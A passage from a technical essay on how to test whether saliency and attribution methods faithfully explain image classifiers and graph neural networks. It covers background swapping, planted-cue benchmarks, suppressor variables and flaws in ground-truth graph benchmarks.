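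Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. Also, a pixel that the lower layers ignore cannot affect the output, even when the upper layers are randomised. A faithful heatmap should leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation, so it should keep some of its structure. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but did clearly better than plain gradients on a test that blurs parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

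Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should respond to what the network has learned. Their objections mean that failing the randomisation test calls for further investigation and passing it proves little. The randomised network is still a useful comparison for interpreting an agreement score. If its heatmaps overlap the annotations as well as the trained network's do, the overlap is no evidence that the trained network uses the object. This holds even if Yona and Greenfeld are right about why the heatmaps are similar.

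### Isolating and swapping the evidence

A more direct check does without heatmaps and experiments on the network. It needs test images with an outline of the annotated object.

1. Run the network on the unchanged images and record which answers are right.
2. Show it the marked region alone, on a neutral background. Use several backgrounds, such as grey, black and noise, in case one of them affects the answer.
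3. Show it the rest alone. Fill the gap with plausible scenery, because a blank hole in the shape of a dog still shows the shape of a dog. Bersch and colleagues inspected every filled scene, since automatic filling often left traces of the object.
4. Swap the background. Paste each object onto a scene from its own class and onto a scene from another class.
5. Paste each object back onto its own background, to measure what pasting alone does.
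6. Compare the accuracies, then compare the answers image by image.

The ImageNet-9 dataset contains images for the swap. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs versions in which the object has the same pixels, size and position and only the background differs. Both images in a pair are composites, so the strangeness of a pasted object affects them about equally.

Step 5 follows *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026), which swapped backgrounds for 40 classifiers. Li excluded a classifier if pasting 800 objects back onto their own surroundings changed its number of correct answers by more than 8. The results also show why an evaluator should look at each class separately. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower against buildings than against plain grey, but only 4 points lower against clouds. Accuracy on dogs fell by about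 2 points at most, whatever the background.

In an example with invented numbers, a network with 100 possible labels classifies 1,000 photographs and gets 900 right. The evaluator uses those 900 in the other steps.

| What the network sees | Right answers out of 900 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region alone | 720 | 80% |
| Rest alone | 180 | 20% |
| Object pasted back onto its own background | 882 | 98% |
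| Object on another background of its class | 846 | 94% |
| Object on a background of another class | 702 | 78% |

Pasting alone lowers accuracy by 2 points. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, since both involve pasting and a new scene. They differ by 144 photographs, so in at least 16% of cases the kind of background determined whether the answer was right, although the whole object was in view.

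These accuracies do not show whether the 180 photographs that the network recognised from the background are the same ones that it recognised from the object. For that the evaluator has to match the answers for each photograph:

| | Rest alone: right | Rest alone: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked region alone: right** | 120 | 600 |
| **Marked region alone: wrong** | 60 | 120 |

In 600 photographs the object was enough and the background was not, which suggests that the network relied on the object. In 60 the background was enough and the object was not. The remaining 240 are inconclusive. $r$ is 600/900, or about 0.67, if none of them count as reliance on the object, and 840/900, or about 0.93, if all of them do.

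In the small model, a perfectly faithful method scores exactly $r$, so here its agreement score would be between 0.67 and 0.93. A method that scored 0.97 would highlight the object more often than the network relied on it, and by the earlier formula it could be faithful in at most 45% of cases. The 60 photographs in the lower left cell are worth examining individually, because a faithful heatmap should mostly leave the object dark in them.

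### What the procedure misses

In the 120 photographs where either the object or the background was enough, the network may have used one or both, and removing one part at a time cannot show which. Putting the object on a conflicting background shows which cue the network follows when the two disagree, but in the original photograph they agreed. Carter and colleagues' remnants have the same limitation. A few pixels can be enough for an answer without being what the network used when given the whole image, and two versions of their search found different sufficient pixels.

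The 120 photographs in which neither part was enough are ambiguous too. The network may need the object and its surroundings together, or it may handle altered images badly. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) warn in *EvalAttAI* that replacing pixels creates sharp contrasts absent from the network's training images, and that the choice of replacement value can drastically change the network's accuracy. Retraining the network on altered images would make them familiar, but the evaluator would then be testing a different network. Pasting has problems too. On Li's second set of photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers in the evaluation group failed the paste-back check.

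A network can also pass this test by using a shortcut that lies inside the marked region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that try to tell COVID-19 X-rays from others by a single irrelevant property. Image sharpness and contrast were enough to do so in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Because sharpness is a property of the whole image, including the lungs, a network that used it could succeed on the lungs alone, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had learned to recognise the disease. To discover the mistake, the evaluator would have to suspect sharpness and then change it while leaving everything else the same.

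### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and trained networks on images in which one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Then they added the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if, for every cue, fewer than 10% switched.

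In one task the network estimated bone age, and the tag marked the pre-puberty group. The team compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. When the network relied on the tag and the X-ray contained it, three gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. With a normal network and the same X-rays, the four methods still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation had both the highest detection score and the highest false alarm score, as expected, because it responds to edges and a tag has very sharp ones. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the evaluator knew about it.

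Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these X-rays, the heatmaps of the network that relied on the tag and those of the normal network had a similarity of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the methods failed to reveal the shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, though, the lower values mean weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ. The difference would be of little use in practice, because a user has no normal network for comparison and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

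They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, participants gave a classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4. Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave it a median of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so they became more cautious but did not reject it. Among participants who had been told what to look for, only those using TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, influences a class, so users can only test suspicions they already have.

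The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment did better, but the snow was plainly visible in the pictures they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown and argues, more optimistically than Adebayo and colleagues, that some of them may be effective.

For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the heatmap on images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with that cue. Knowing how people collected the data can raise such suspicions. DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so they had reason to take the highlighted markers seriously. They then swapped the markers to test whether the network used them.

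## Building tests in which the right answer is planted

DeGrave and colleagues tested the side markers on X-rays because they already suspected them. Researchers who make the training data themselves do not have to guess, because they decide which features predict the label and therefore know what an accurate network must have used. The reference answer then describes the network instead of an annotator's opinion. In terms of the small model, they set $r$ rather than estimating it.

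### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, from another. Each of the 100 pairings has 1,000 images, so the object gives no clue to the scene. Yang and Kim then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images, and checked what each network needed:

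| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so each network depends on its own half of the picture. If a method highlights the dog when it explains the scene network, a program can count that as an error.

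Yang and Kim compare heatmaps in pairs, because a method that always produced a blank heatmap would never make a mistake on a test that only counted bright pixels on the dog. For their model contrast score, they scale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, average the brightness of the object's pixels, and subtract the scene network's average from the object network's.

The subtraction also removes the advantage of an object finder. In the small model, the object network has $r = 1$, so a method's agreement with the object's outline is $q + (1-q)h$. The scene network has $r = 0$, which leaves $(1-q)h$. The difference is exactly $q$, the method's faithfulness. A method that outlines the dog whatever the network does gets a difference of zero. (This assumes that $q$ and $h$ are the same for both networks, and the real score averages brightness instead of counting hits.)

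Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the heatmap methods, and the concept-based method TCAV did slightly better. Guided Backpropagation gave the object similar importance for both networks, as expected from its results on the randomisation test.

The second score, the input dependence rate, uses only the scene network. It compares the heatmaps for the same scene with and without a pasted dog, and counts a success if the region where the dog is pasted is dimmer when the dog is there. Random regions succeed about half the time. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best. Even a faithful method might not reach 100%, since the dog sometimes covers scenery that did not matter either.

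For the third score, the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's outputs were almost the same with and without it. They expected the heatmap's brightness in that region to change by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and plain gradients mostly met this expectation, but most of the other methods made the region much brighter in over 80% of images. This result is harder to interpret because the adjusted dog may contain evidence for and against a class that cancels out, and Yang and Kim kept only the positive part of each heatmap. A faithful method could then highlight the dog because the network did respond to it.

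Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They trained ten networks to classify scenes. In the first network's training images, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. This network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without. For a network trained with dogs in all ten kinds of scene, removing the dog lowered the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The dog should therefore fade from the heatmaps as more kinds of scene contain it. It faded in Grad-CAM's heatmaps, but Guided Backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges.

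### Forcing the network to use the cue

A network can ignore a planted cue if something else in the picture predicts the label equally well. The first of those ten networks could have learned to recognise bamboo and ignored the dog. The fall to 78% suggests that it used the dog, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that such tests use images unlike the training data. This network's training images included no bamboo forest without a dog, so some of its errors may come from unfamiliarity.

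Their remedy is to make the rest of the picture useless. They take photographs from two classes and keep each label with probability $r_z$, otherwise flipping it. (They write $r$ for this probability, which is unrelated to the $r$ of the small model.) A network that looks only at the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r_z, 1-r_z)$. At $r_z = 0.5$ the labels are coin flips, and the content doesn't help predict them. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive. A network that does better than the limit must be using the cue. Luck can't realistically explain a high score, because the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 coin flips correctly is below $10^{-43}$.

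The reference answer is the region that the manipulation changes. When different classes get different cues, Zhou and colleagues combine all the regions, because the absence of a cue can also be evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and a heatmap that highlights the empty top would be correct.

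They trained 100 networks, each on a pair of easily confused bird species with randomly reassigned labels and one of five manipulations: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe with altered colours or a stripe of noise. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total importance that falls inside the manipulated region $F$:

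$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The share should be close to 100%, since only the manipulation predicts the label. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently reached this level. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a heatmap of random numbers.

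The methods usually found the evidence more easily when it was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one, so their explanations of negative predictions were less reliable. SHAP also found large watermarks better than small ones, although people need the most help with cues they could overlook. As the networks came to depend more on the cue during training, the share of importance given to it rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks.

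Natural images rarely have just one useful cue, so Zhou and colleagues also tried values of $r_z$ between 0.5 and 1, which leave the bird partly informative. The manipulation's correct share of the credit is then no longer a single number, but they used Shapley values to calculate that an almost perfect network should give it at least $1.5 - r_z$, or 70% when $r_z = 0.8$. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell, as it should, when the bird became more informative. They saw no such trend for the other manipulations, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

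### Asking the network for the reference answer

Zhou and colleagues infer what a network uses from its accuracy, so they need networks that are nearly perfect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who separate what generated the data from what the model does, measure the model's behaviour directly. Their framework starts from FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds made of six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. The combination of parts determines the class. To find the importance $g_j$ of part $S_j$, they remove it and see how far the network's output $f$ falls:

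$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Because the birds are drawn by computer, removing a wing reveals the background behind it rather than leaving a hole. The training images already include birds with missing parts, so the altered bird resembles images the network was trained on. The reference answer also remains valid when the network is wrong. If the bird's wings define its class but the network relies on the tail, the reference answer marks the tail as important.

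Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes with 47 classes. For a second test, they made tables with three numerical columns, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was positive when

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6$$

A network learned these labels, and a column's importance was the change in the network's output when the column's value dropped by one step. Overlap is 1 for a perfect match. Separation measures how well a heatmap distinguishes important pixels from random ones, and a random heatmap gets 0.5. Four of the methods they tested scored as follows.

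| Method | Silhouettes: overlap | Silhouettes: separation | Tables: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |

On the silhouettes, LIME ranked last on one measure and first on the other. Its patches follow the bird's outline, so it rarely highlights the background, but it does not identify which part of the bird mattered. The differences in overlap are small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was about 0.43 for the two gradient-based methods.

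The gradient's near-perfect score on the tables is less informative than it seems, because the gradient and the reference answer measure almost the same thing. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a column, and the reference answer measures the effect of a change of 0.01. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP were set up to compare each value with zero. If the model is the formula above, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.5$, lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 reduces the sum by about 0.00006 and lowering $x_3$ by 0.01 reduces it by about 0.0014, so the third column looks more than twenty times as important. Setting them to zero instead reduces the sum by 0.5 and 0.09, so the first column looks more important. Both rankings are correct for the change they measure, and planting the data does not settle which change should define "importance".

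Removing parts one at a time also misses overlapping evidence, as it did with objects and backgrounds. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the network, both get an importance near zero.

### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Another test also uses planted objects, but on backgrounds designed to give no clue to the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the colour, size, rotation and position of the shapes, drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same collection, and used new backgrounds for testing. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, which they could not have done from the backgrounds.

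The reference answer is the shape's outline mask, and the score is the cosine similarity between mask and heatmap, which is 1 when the two are proportional. This score is stricter than the evidence justifies, because the design shows only that the background cannot give the answer. The network may need only part of the shape, such as the corners that distinguish a triangle from a square. A heatmap spread evenly over a quarter of the shape's pixels would score 0.5, even if the network used exactly that quarter.

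Domeniconi and colleagues mainly used the shapes to find out which tests of explanations can be trusted when no planted answer exists. They ran ten explanation methods on the four networks and checked whether heatmaps that matched the shapes scored better on each test. Average Drop, a common test that multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures the loss of confidence, had the weakest correlation with the planted answer. In a separate check on ImageNet photographs, a heatmap with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well on Average Drop as real explanations.

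### A useful input that says nothing about the label

Zhou et al. and Domeniconi et al. both count importance assigned outside the planted region as an error, because nothing there predicts the label. But an input that doesn't predict the label on its own can still improve a prediction when combined with other inputs. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming et al. (2024) call such inputs suppressor variables and consider them a basic problem for the field.

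The simplest example has two inputs. In the version that Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use, the first input is a signal plus noise and the second is the noise alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Let the signal $s$ be the label, either +1 or −1, and let the noise $d$ be independent of it.

| Label $s$ | Noise $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
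|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| +1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Knowing that $x_2$ is 3 does not help, since both labels occur with that value, and knowing that $x_1$ is 2 is not enough either. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the best guess is right 69% of the time from $x_1$ alone and 50% of the time from $x_2$ alone. The subtraction always gives the right label.

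The gradient and two versions of SHAP all give $x_2$ a nonzero score. The gradient of $x_1 - x_2$ is $(1, -1)$, so it gives both inputs weights of equal size. One version of SHAP, which changes inputs without regard to how they are related in the data, splits the first row's output of +1 into +4 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. The other, which averages over values that usually occur together, gives about 0.88 to $x_1$ and 0.12 to $x_2$.

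Haufe and colleagues think a suppressor should get zero importance for most of the purposes people have in mind. They propose as a necessary condition that a method give importance only to features statistically associated with the target. They list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients among the methods that violate this condition. A doctor may reject a model that highlights the patient's age when diagnosing a disease unrelated to age. But the model may be using age to correct a blood pressure reading, because normal blood pressure rises with age. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute may be removing that attribute's influence on another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls importance given to suppressors a false positive.

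Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how badly a reader could misinterpret Shapley values. In their example, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but the formula also predicts 125 for a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. For the same glucose reading, a good model therefore gives a lower probability of diabetes to a patient who ate more carbohydrate. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are negative, and someone who took them as facts about the disease would conclude that a large breakfast protects against it.

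The argument for marking $x_2$ is that the model uses it. Changing $x_2$ from 3 to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 4 raises the output from 1 to 4. Without $x_2$, accuracy drops from 100% to 69%. If an explanation omits $x_2$, the reader can't work out why the model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is 4. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend this approach for people who have to deal with a particular model. They simulated loan applicants who improved their most important features one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much more when those features were picked using explanations based on what the model used than when they were picked using explanations that spread credit among correlated features. Spreading credit worked better for discovering which genes affect a drug response, because the researcher cares about the biology and not about one model.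 Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing $x_2$". Haufe and colleagues note that, in a nearly identical example, intervening on the noise would not affect the output. That is true if the noise changes in the world, because $x_1$ then changes by the same amount and the subtraction cancels it, but editing only the second input does change the output. A claim about what the model's output depended on concerns this kind of edit, so marking $x_2$ is faithful. The mistake comes when a reader then infers that $x_2$ is a sign of the disease because the model used it. Haufe and colleagues accept that purposes differ, and mention a developer who wants to know all the features a model uses in order to drop the rest. That developer needs an explanation that marks $x_2$.

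Their condition is also too strict as a general rule. Suppose that the label is positive when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is any help in predicting the label, but the two together determine it, so a method that satisfied the condition could mark neither. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at features one at a time is insufficient. Their own version of the Shapley value assigns breakfast no importance and still allows for such combinations, but it requires knowing which variables cause which. An expert may know this for a table of medical measurements, but nobody knows it for the pixels of a photograph.

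Suppressors matter for the planted tests as well. A network can compare the centre of a photograph with the area around it to detect that the centre has been darkened, but that area is outside the region where Zhou and colleagues expect all the importance to be. Similarly, a filter that detects the edge of a shape on a crowded page subtracts the pixels on one side from those on the other, much like $x_1 - x_2$. *Feature salience* (2026) suggests that a watermark over an object can itself be a suppressor, which a network uses to remove the watermark's effect on the object. So some of the importance that these benchmarks count as wrong may be correct. Suppressors are unlikely to account for all of it, especially with a watermark, which a network can recognise with little help from the rest of the photograph.

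An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by deciding beforehand what the benchmark should measure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines important features as those related to the label and builds its reference answers from that definition. Such a benchmark suits methods meant to discover facts about the data, but it would penalise a method that correctly reports how a model subtracts noise.

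### From planted cues to natural data

A planted test measures how well an explanation method works on a network built for the test. A method that is faithful to that network may not be faithful to one trained on ordinary photographs. Yang and Kim say that there is no guarantee of correct explanations for real images, but argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is reasonable for errors such as highlighting a dog that the network ignores. It is less convincing when the artificial test poses a difficulty that ordinary photographs may not. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes to challenge coarse heatmaps, and a method that blurs a tiny triangle may still do well on a photograph with one large animal.

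The planted cues are also simpler than most natural evidence. A watermark is compact and has sharp edges, and the network has no other way to get the answer. A network that recognises a cow may combine the texture of its coat, the shape of its head and the grass under it, any of which would be enough in some photographs. Researchers can plant several overlapping cues, but then the test loses the single correct answer that made it attractive. This happened when Zhou and colleagues left the birds partly informative.

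Some explanation methods look more accurate than they are when the planted cue is conspicuous. *Feature salience* reports that the importance these methods give a feature depends more on how visually striking it is than on how informative it is. A method with this bias would find a bright watermark whether or not the network used it, and would miss a slight difference in sharpness between two hospitals' X-rays. Including networks trained with the same watermark placed on images at random, so that it predicts nothing, would expose the bias.

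Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model, in which developers train a network that must use a known cue and check whether their explanation method finds it. The result is more relevant if the network has the same architecture as the real one, the images come from the same source and the cue resembles the one the developers are worried about. If the method misses a faint stripe planted in X-rays from their own hospital, they have good reason not to trust a heatmap that shows no problem with the real model. Finding the stripe shows only that the method can find stripes, and it could still miss a different cue that the real model may have picked up and nobody thought of planting.

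## Making sure the planted answer is the one the model found

A network can ignore a planted cue and rely on something else in the data. Researchers have studied this problem most directly in graph neural networks.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, which might encode the type of atom. Each layer updates every node's numbers by combining them with its neighbours' numbers, so after three layers they can reflect anything within three steps of the node. The network then labels single nodes, or pools all the numbers to label the whole graph. Explanation methods for these networks usually score nodes or edges.

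### The house benchmark

The standard test dates from 2019, when Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, a method that searches for a small set of edges that preserves the network's output. They generated a random graph and attached "houses" to it, each a square of four nodes with a fifth on top as the roof. The network learns which nodes belong to a house. In BA-2Motifs, a later version, it learns to distinguish graphs with a house from graphs with a ring of five nodes. An explanation counts as correct if it returns the house's six edges.

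A network need not use all six edges of the house to be correct. The roof and the top of the square form a triangle, and if triangles are rare in the rest of the graph, finding one is enough to find the house. A faithful explanation of such a network would return only the triangle's three edges, and the benchmark would count the other three as missing.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) found common pitfalls in three areas of such evaluations: generating synthetic data, the evaluation metrics, and the final presentation of the explanation. In the house benchmark, one can use entropy to measure how much a part of the house reveals about the label. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible labels have probabilities $p_k$, it equals $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. A shape predicts the label well if little entropy remains once one knows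 whether the shape is present.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 graphs contain a house, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Every house contains a triangle, and 10 of the other graphs contain one by chance. Graphs without a triangle have no house, so no uncertainty remains about their labels. Of the 510 graphs with a triangle, 500 have a house, which leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty, or 0.07 bits averaged over all 1,000 graphs. The triangle has half of the house's edges but removes 93% of the uncertainty about the label, so training does little to make the network learn the rest of the house.

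### Five pitfalls

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identifies five ways such a comparison can fail because the network does not use the reference answer. The triangle is an example of what the paper calls redundant evidence.

Another pitfall is the bias term, a constant that a network adds to its scores, which can make one class the default. A network can learn to answer "ring" unless it finds a house. Nothing in a ring graph then triggers the answer "ring", so no faithful explanation can return the ring. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a graph network whose steps they could convert into small, readable decision trees. They found that on BA-2Motifs it had learned to detect houses and treated rings as "not a house".

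Some reference answers are also so easy to guess that an explanation method can find them without using the network. Every node of a house is within two steps of every other, so a program that returns a node's nearest neighbours will recover much of the house. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review that summarises these pitfalls, also mentions personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them when it keeps restarting at one node. Both are graph equivalents of the object finder in the small model.

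A weak network also causes trouble because it may not recognise the planted shape in every graph. Suppose a network with two possible labels is right 80% of the time. It might recognise the shape in 60% of the graphs and guess in the other 40%, getting half of those right. In the graphs where it guesses, the planted shape is the wrong reference answer, even when the network guesses the right label.

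The last pitfall comes from the network's architecture. Many graph networks average the numbers of all a node's neighbours. If a house node is also attached to a node outside the house, the outside node changes the average and therefore the output. An explanation that gives the outside node some importance correctly reflects the network's behaviour, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

Faber and colleagues built three replacement benchmarks. In the infection benchmark, the network predicts how many steps separate each node from the nearest infected one, and the reference answer is the path between them. When there is only one shortest path, removing any edge on it changes the distance, so the network cannot succeed with half of the evidence as it can with the house. The path still leaves out the healthy neighbours, which are evidence that no infected node is closer.

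In the community benchmark, the model must predict which group of densely connected nodes a node belongs to, so the evidence is spread over many neighbours. The third benchmark includes negative evidence, which is neighbours that count against a label. It also tests for saturation, where a node has so much evidence for its label that slightly more or less hardly changes the output. The gradient is then close to zero even though the evidence as a whole determines the answer.

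### A second rule in the same data

Redundant evidence is at least part of the planted house shape. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a rule that does not depend on the shape itself. They calculated the average degree (the average number of edges per node) of every graph in four synthetic datasets with two classes each.

| Dataset | What distinguishes the classes | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
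|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | Ring or house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | No shape or a grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | One of grid and house, or both | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue or green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets the ranges do not overlap, so a network can label every graph correctly by comparing its average degree with a threshold. In BA2Motif, a graph with a ring has 25 nodes and 25 edges. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree is 2. The house has as many nodes as the ring but one more edge, which raises the average to 52/25, or 2.08.

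To find out which rule networks learn, Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures, and all reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets. GIN and GC are convolutional, meaning that each layer has its own learned weights. GESN applies one layer repeatedly with untrained connection weights, and only its final step is trained. The researchers compared explanations with two reference answers: the planted shape, and the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. The explanations below come from CAM, which measures how much each node contributes to the class score. The agreement score is the AUROC, the probability that the explanation ranks a random node from the reference answer above a random node outside it. A random explanation scores about 0.5.

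| Dataset and network | Agreement with planted shape | Agreement with high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif, GESN | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| BA2Motif, GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA2Motif, GC | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid, GESN | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| BA2grid, GC | 1.000 | 0.731 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the average degree, while the convolutional networks relied more on the planted shapes. An evaluator who knew only about the shapes would have blamed CAM for its lower scores on GESN. On HouseColors, where average degree is useless, CAM's agreement with the planted shape was at least 0.99 for all three architectures.

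Their evidence that a second rule exists is conclusive, because it comes from counting edges. The evidence about which network uses which rule is weaker, because it assumes that the explanations used to reveal the rule are faithful. It is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests, since GC's explanations on BA2Motif agree better with the high-degree nodes than with the house. Integrated Gradients, which they also tested, agreed perfectly with the high-degree nodes for GIN on BA2grid. They attribute this to the gradient, which they think favours well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no meaningful information of their own.

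A direct test would use a graph on which the rules give different answers. Adding one edge to the random part of a ring graph raises its average degree to 2.08 without creating a house. If the network then labels the graph "house", it is probably counting edges, provided the new edge does not complete a triangle.

The same thing can happen with real data. On PROTEINS, a dataset for recognising enzymes, the readable network that Müller and colleagues trained counted certain kinds of parts in each protein and ignored how they were connected. If a biochemist marked a particular arrangement of parts as the reason, the mark would give no information about how this network made its decisions.

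### Accepting several answers, or checking the one there is

If several reference answers are valid, an evaluator can accept any of them. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, do this in GraphXAI, a software library that includes a generator of synthetic graphs called ShapeGGen. Their agreement score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that the explanation and the reference answer share by the number that appear in either. They compute it for every valid answer and keep the best match:

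$$\mathrm{GEA} = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \frac{|M^g \cap M^p|}{|M^g \cup M^p|}$$

$M^p$ is the set of parts that the explanation marks, and $\zeta$ is the collection of valid reference answers. An explanation that marks only the triangle scores 3/6 against the house, but it scores 1 if the collection includes the triangle.

Agarwal and colleagues' real example is MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. A carbon ring with an NH₂ group and one with an NO₂ group are both valid reasons for the label. Each explanation is scored against the reason it matches best, so a method is not penalised for finding one rather than the other, but this can also reward a mistake. If a molecule contains both and the network relies only on NO₂, an explanation that highlights NH₂ still gets a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that a trained network may capture only one of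 the reasons or something else entirely. ShapeGGen is meant to avoid redundant answers, trivial answers and weak networks, but no generator can guarantee what a network will learn from its data. The set of accepted reasons also has to be complete, and high-degree nodes would have been easy to leave out before Fontanesi and colleagues counted the edges.

*BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, looks for evidence that the network has adopted a planted cue. It takes nodes that a network labels wrongly, adds misleading edges called decoys and retrains the network. It evaluates explanations only for the nodes that the new network labels correctly, on the reasoning that the change shows the network used the decoys. It then measures what share of the explanation consists of decoys and what share of the decoys the explanation contains. The filter is sensible, but retraining alone can change a few predictions,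 and a corrected label does not show that the network needed every decoy.

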